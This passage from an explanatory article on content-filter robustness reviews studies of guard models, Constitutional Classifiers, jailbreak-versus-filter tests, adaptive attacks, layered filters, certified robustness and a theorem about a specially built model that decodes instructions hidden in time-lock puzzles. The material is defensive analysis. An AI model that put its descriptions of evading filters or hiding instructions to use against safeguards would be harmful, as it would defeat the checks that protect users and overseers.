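The imbalance between harmless and toxic comments may be a simpler explanation for much of the Jigsaw result. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments for BERT, so at least 88% of its successes were harmless comments that it made BERT label toxic. If the test had the same mix, a classifier that labelled everything harmless would have scored at least 88%, well above any of the defences. For RoBERTa, it would have scored at least 76%.

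Switching off the main head moves the model in that direction. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the Jigsaw heads mostly detect toxicity. Disabling two heads in RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the unaltered comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. They report a drop of at most 0.6 points on ordinary comments, but only 7.9% of those comments were toxic. A forum that wants to catch disguised abuse would need separate results for toxic comments.

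The representation-shift figures are also optimistic, because they come from the best of ten passes through the training data. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw texts fell from 69.0% after its best pass to 12.4% after the next one.

### Updating the classifier after each new attack

A developer who can't anticipate every alteration can add new ones to A(x) as they appear. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on guard models that screen requests to a chatbot:

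1. The developer finds an attack that got through.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, in the same style but with different harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the guard model further on the variants, mixed with harmless requests.

The study used six types of attack and gave the developer one example of each. Further training of Llama Guard 2 reduced the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6% on average, or more than 240-fold. For modified versions of those attacks, which the model had not seen, the reduction was 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. The modified attacks therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% kept by the unmodified types.

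Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns, in effect automatic keyword rules, to block the attacks. The patterns reduced successful attacks of the same types more than 15-fold, but they lost more of their effect on the modified versions than the retrained guard model did.

Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the developer repeated the one example, attacks of both types still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each type, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

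The guard model refused only slightly more harmless requests after the update. That result is slightly optimistic, because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, which was probably not in Llama Guard 2's earlier training data.

The method does not stop the first successful attack, so it suits a ticket forum, where one missed offer does little damage, better than a system in which a single answer could be disastrous. Someone also has to notice the attack, and anyone who can get false examples into the updates can poison them.

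### Training from written rules

Anthropic generates almost all of the harmful training examples for its Constitutional Classifiers before any attack occurs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful categories, such as producing restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them, applies known attack techniques, and combines these changes. The developers add a large pool of harmless text and train one classifier for users' prompts and another for the chatbot's answers.

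This widens A(x) by drawing many subjects from the rules and altering each in many ways. When the policy changes, the developers can rewrite the rules and generate new data instead of waiting for people to label posts. In the developers' tests, detection generally improved as they added more types of alteration.

The company reports that with a version of the classifiers that blocks chemical-weapons information, the system refused more than 95% of 5,681 attack attempts built from alterations not used in training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It also reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%.

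An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a much stricter prototype, and none found a single method that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed. The human test therefore provides little evidence about the version with the low refusal rate.

Many of the best attempts against the prototype involved rewording a harmful question to look harmless. Sharma and colleagues think these attempts mostly exploited the automatic grading, which gave credit for general technical detail.

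### Cheaper successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the earlier design by splitting information up or disguising the answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Their replacement reads the two together. This took more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it.

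In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already calculates while writing its answer. The probe takes almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, whose score is averaged with the probe's. Averaging works well because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do. A forum that rents a language model from another company usually can't see those internal numbers, so it couldn't build the probe.

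| Design | Computation, compared with the first row | Serious bypasses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

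A serious bypass is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The savings in computation are large and easy to believe. The ranking by security is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The designs were also tested on different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed during testing.

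Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop.

Participants in the paid testing programme found no attack on the third design that worked for all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

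## What testing and theory say a filter can guarantee

A test result depends on who does the testing and how long they keep trying, as the different results of Anthropic's paid testers and the outside experts showed. A proof doesn't depend on either, but it covers only the changes its authors defined in advance.

### Three claims about one filter

A vendor who tells the ticket forum that a filter is robust could mean any of three things.

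| Claim | How someone supports it | What the forum learns |
|---|---|---|
| It stops a fixed set of attacks | Runs a list of altered texts through the filter | The detection rate for texts like those on the list |
| It withstands an adaptive attacker | Lets an attacker adjust each attempt to the filter's responses | The success rate of attackers with similar skill, access and time |
| It is correct for every change in a defined set | Proves that no change in the set gives a wrong label | A guarantee for that set, but nothing about other changes |

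An unsuccessful adaptive test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. The usual 95% upper limit on the chance p that an attempt succeeds comes from solving

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To limit that chance to about 3%, the tester would need roughly 100,000 unsuccessful attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their earlier ones.

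### Six filters and ten known techniques

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters as part of a complete chatbot system. The filter checks the user's prompt, the chatbot answers, and the filter checks the answer. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both checks and still produces a harmful answer.

One study collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. It then tested ten published attack techniques on seven chatbots, though not in every combination. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one of six filters.

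That finding would be trivial if it depended on Meta's Prompt Guard, which flagged every harmless prompt in the test, much as it had on NotInject. The next table gives the results on ordinary prompts with no attack applied.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
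| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 with a detection prompt | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

(InjecGuard looks for injected instructions, so it isn't designed to catch a harmful request in plain words.)

The finding doesn't depend on Prompt Guard, because OpenAI's o3 missed at most 9% of cases in any combination of technique and chatbot, while Llama Guard missed up to 48% and OpenAI's moderation service up to 81%. A few of the other published miss rates can't be right. For one technique against GPT-4o, the published figures have Prompt Guard catching 99% of the prompts at the first check but missing 29% at both checks, when no more than 1% could have passed the first.

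o3's low miss rate comes with more false alarms. On a forum with 99,000 permitted posts, its rate of 14% would mean 13,860 of them. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because Xin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless prompts on sensitive topics. o3 also cost almost a cent per sample, or $960 for 100,000, although that price covers a prompt and an answer rather than a single post.

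Xin and colleagues added a small adaptive test to the July 2026 version of their study, which was first published in December 2025. The test used one chatbot, Mistral 7B, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. Without the filter, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. With the filter in place, an attacker who ignored it succeeded 28.4% of the time, and one who took its verdicts into account succeeded 88.3% of the time. The filter therefore prevented 71% of the successes when the attacker ignored it, but less than 10% when the attacker adapted to it.

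The adaptive attacker needed 3.42 rounds on average instead of 2.03. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes, but here the attacker needed only 1.39 more rounds.

### How both findings can hold

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks defeated several published detectors more than 90% of the time.

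This is consistent with the main result of the pipeline study. Suppose one filter catches disguise A but misses disguise B, while another catches B but misses A. Then each disguise has a filter that catches it, although neither filter catches both.

A filter that catches all ten known techniques may still miss an eleventh. Most of the ten were designed to get past a chatbot's own training, not a separate filter, so the prompts often remained easy to recognise as harmful. An attacker who knows about the filter has a reason to make them harder to recognise. CAD, the detector that deletes malicious sentences, showed this pattern on a smaller scale when it stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but not every adaptive one.

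A forum needs both kinds of test because some sellers work harder than others to get past the filter. Most will post an offer in their own words or copy a trick they have seen, and a fixed test gives a fair estimate of how many of them the filter will stop. A few will keep experimenting, and if one of them finds a wording that works and shares it, others can copy it. The detection rate from the fixed test then no longer applies.

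### The arithmetic of layers

A forum can run several filters and block a post if any of them flags it. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of prohibited posts. If their errors are independent, the combination misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those posts. If all three miss the same posts, the combination still misses 10%.

Most real combinations probably fall in between, because some posts are harder than others for every filter. Suppose a tenth of banned posts are hard, and each filter misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall. Even if the errors are independent within each group, all three filters miss

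0.1 × 0.64³ + 0.9 × 0.04³ ≈ 2.6%

of the banned posts, about 26 times the figure for full independence. Multiplying published miss rates can therefore greatly exaggerate the protection.

False positives accumulate too. If five filters each wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If they all flag the same harmless posts, the total remains 2%. Ideally, the forum would choose filters that miss different banned posts but wrongly flag the same harmless ones, though it may not find any.

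The forum can also change how many filters must agree. The next table assumes 1,000 banned posts, 99,000 permitted ones, and filters that make independent errors at the same rates, missing 10% of banned posts and flagging 2% of permitted ones.

| Rule | Banned posts missed | Permitted posts banned |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 100 | 1,980 |
| Ban if any of three flags the post | 1 | 5,822 |
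| Ban if at least two of three flag it | 28 | 117 |
| Ban only if all three flag it | 271 | 1 |

The two-out-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, but as with the panels of models, this depends on the filters making mistakes independently. If they made identical mistakes, every row would match the first.

The pipeline study gives some evidence that filters have different weaknesses. In attacks on Llama 3.1, one technique got every prompt past GradSafe and 76% past OpenAI's moderation service, but only 20% past Llama Guard and 1% past o3. These miss rates were measured for each filter separately, so they don't show how often two filters missed the same prompt. A forum can measure this by running its filters on the same labelled posts and counting the posts that all of them miss.

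Layers can also slow down an adaptive attacker. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, a seller would have an even chance of success after about seven attempts. At 0.1%, it would take about 700 attempts, and the forum could slow them further by limiting how often an account posts. Telling the seller which filter blocked a post would reduce that advantage.

### Proving the label for every substitution

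Some researchers try to prove that no wording in a defined set fools the classifier, rather than search for one that does. The word-count classifier, for example, gives the ticket offer a score of 0.81, from weights that add up to 1.45. Suppose four of the offer's words have allowed substitutes.

| Word | Weight | Allowed substitutes | Lowest weight among them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| tickets | 0.5 | passes, seats | 0.3 |
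| concert | 0.1 | gig, show | −0.1 |
| each | 0.4 | apiece | 0.1 |
| want | 0.2 | need | 0.0 |
| All other words | 0.25 | none | 0.25 |

The substitutions can produce 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 36, versions of the post. The lowest possible total is 0.55, which gives a score of 0.63. Since the threshold is 0.5, this proves that the forum will ban all 36 versions, without testing each one. Such a proof is called a certificate.

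Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for small neural networks, where the calculation is harder because words affect the score together. Their method is called interval bound propagation:

1. For each word in a text, the method lists up to eight similar words. A language model removes those that don't fit the sentence.
2. The classifier represents every word as a list of numbers. At each position in the list, the method records the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes.
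3. It carries these ranges through every calculation in the network, so each intermediate result also has a lowest and a highest possible value.
4. If the worst possible final score still gives the correct label, the classifier is correct for every combination of substitutions.

The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two intermediate results are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean a successful attack exists. Jia and colleagues trained the classifier to keep its ranges narrow as well as to label texts correctly.

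The test used film reviews, and a typical review had 10³¹ allowed versions. The table gives results for one type of network on 1,000 reviews.

| Training | Correct after a search for bad substitutions | Proved correct for all substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The search can miss combinations of substitutions that fool the classifier, and the proof can fail even when no such combination exists, so the true share of reviews that withstand every substitution lies between the two columns. That range is very narrow for the last classifier, but runs from 0.3% to 35.2% for the one trained on random copies.

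The guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. However, the proofs for 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler solution, making the classifier treat all similar words as identical. But when they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included both "good" and "terrible".

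### Certificates for larger models

Interval bounds work poorly in deep networks because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that these bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a small model by current standards. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes later certificates that work with any model architecture.

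Many of these use randomized smoothing. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) writes this as

g(w) = the label c with the highest probability P[f(T(w)) = c]

where w is the text, T(w) is a random alteration of it and f is the original classifier. *CluCERT* alters texts by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones.

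A simpler version, which only hides words, shows where the guarantee comes from. The ticket offer has 15 words. Suppose each copy shows three of them, chosen at random, and the classifier labels 85% of all possible copies "ban". If the seller changes one word, that word appears in 3 out of 15 copies, or 20%. The other copies are unchanged, so at least 65% still get the label "ban". Changing two words could affect 37% of the copies and leave only 48% with that label, which is less than a majority, so the certificate covers one changed word but not two. As with the vote of fifty models against poisoning, a larger majority gives a stronger guarantee.

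This example also shows why smoothing can reduce accuracy. A copy that shows only "for", "me" and "if" contains no evidence of an offer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% with SAFER, an earlier smoothing method.

Later certificates cover more kinds of edits. *Text-CRS* (2023) adds reordering, insertion and deletion. *CERT-ED* (2024) covers any mixture of added, deleted and substituted words up to a maximum number of edits. That could include a very short injected instruction, if it has no more words than that maximum.

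### Why free rewording lies outside the proof

A certificate is hard to extend to paraphrases because, as in adversarial training, every text it covers must have the same correct label.

Rewording the original ticket offer as "I've got a spare pair for Saturday, row F, sixty each" takes 14 word edits, and the correct label is still "ban". Replacing "£60 each" with "free" takes only two edits but changes the correct label to "allow". Any certificate that covers enough edits to include the rewording would therefore also guarantee that the forum bans the free offer.

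The forum would need the set of all texts that mean the same as a given offer, and nobody has a formula for that set. A language model could list thousands of paraphrases, but checking them would prove nothing about any paraphrase missing from the list.

A model that is robust to word substitution isn't reliably robust to other rewording. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which models trained with interval bounds remained vulnerable to changes in syntax and meaning. Jia and colleagues call robustness to substitution "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language.

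### A theorem about fast filters

Other theoretical work shows what filters can't do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on five premises:

1. **The filter is much faster than the model.** If the model can run for t steps, the filter must take fewer than about t^ε, where ε is some number below 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take fewer than a million. The proof might therefore not cover a filter that needs a hundredth of the model's computation.
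2. **Time-lock puzzles exist.** Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
3. **There are many innocent prompts.** The attacker needs enough freedom in the choice of words to hide information there.
4. **The filter must let innocent prompts through.** Otherwise, it could simply reject everything.
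5. **The model is specially constructed.** It looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solves them and obeys what it finds.

The puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, squaring 3 ten times, and keeping only the remainder from division by 77 after each step, gives 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

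In the proof, the attacker knows the primes and uses the result to encrypt a harmful instruction, which then looks like random digits. The attacker uses those digits to choose each word of an innocent-looking prompt. An ordinary writer would choose among the possible words at random, so a fast filter can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt without solving the puzzle. The special model has enough time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. On ordinary prompts, it almost always behaves like a normal model.

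Therefore, no general recipe can take any untrusted model and produce a much faster prompt filter that catches every harmful prompt. Filters may still work on the models people use today, because the theorem shows only that some vulnerable model exists. It also doesn't give a minimum success rate for real attacks.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That precedent is a good reason to take the construction seriously when a model comes from an untrusted source, since a malicious developer could build such a model on purpose.

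They also prove stronger results under other assumptions. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more time can't detect the hidden instruction. A similar theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, but it uses a specially constructed definition of harm, in which an answer is harmful because of the message hidden in it.

A filter might destroy the hidden information by rewording the prompt. Ball and colleagues rule this out only for edits that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) would survive, and they note that fully provable watermarks don't yet exist.

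They conclude from these results that external filters can't make a model safe, but they prove this only if "safe" means safe for every possible model and prompt. Their argument does support also checking a model's internal calculations, as Anthropic's linear probe does. A model that has solved the puzzle may hold the decoded instruction in those calculations, where a probe could perhaps detect it without solving the puzzle again.

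### Posts that people have to understand

Ball and colleagues write about prompts for language models, so applying their theorem to forum posts is a matter of analysis rather than proof.

A time-lock puzzle that takes hours to solve doesn't help the seller, because buyers have to recognise a ticket offer within seconds. A filter that reads as well as ordinary members could therefore recognise any offer they can understand. Building such a filter may still be difficult, because members understand hints and jokes that a small classifier misses, and a model that understands them might be too slow or expensive to run on every post. Better classifiers could overcome these limits without breaking any cryptography.

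The result about secret keys fits private code words more closely. If only ten people know that "umbrellas" means tickets, neither a filter nor a moderator could detect their offers from the text alone. To sell to strangers, they would need wording that strangers understand, which would also make the offers easier to detect.

Injected instructions are different because they are meant for the classifier to process. A forum that puts a small, fast filter in front of a slow prompted classifier roughly matches the setup in the theorem. The attack would still need a classifier built to decode hidden puzzles, which is mainly a concern if the forum downloads its model from someone it doesn't trust.

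A short post also can't hold this particular puzzle. With a number n of 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, the hidden string would exceed 4,000 bits. If the writer's free choices encoded four bits per word, the post would need more than 1,000 words, and the forum could block it with a length limit.
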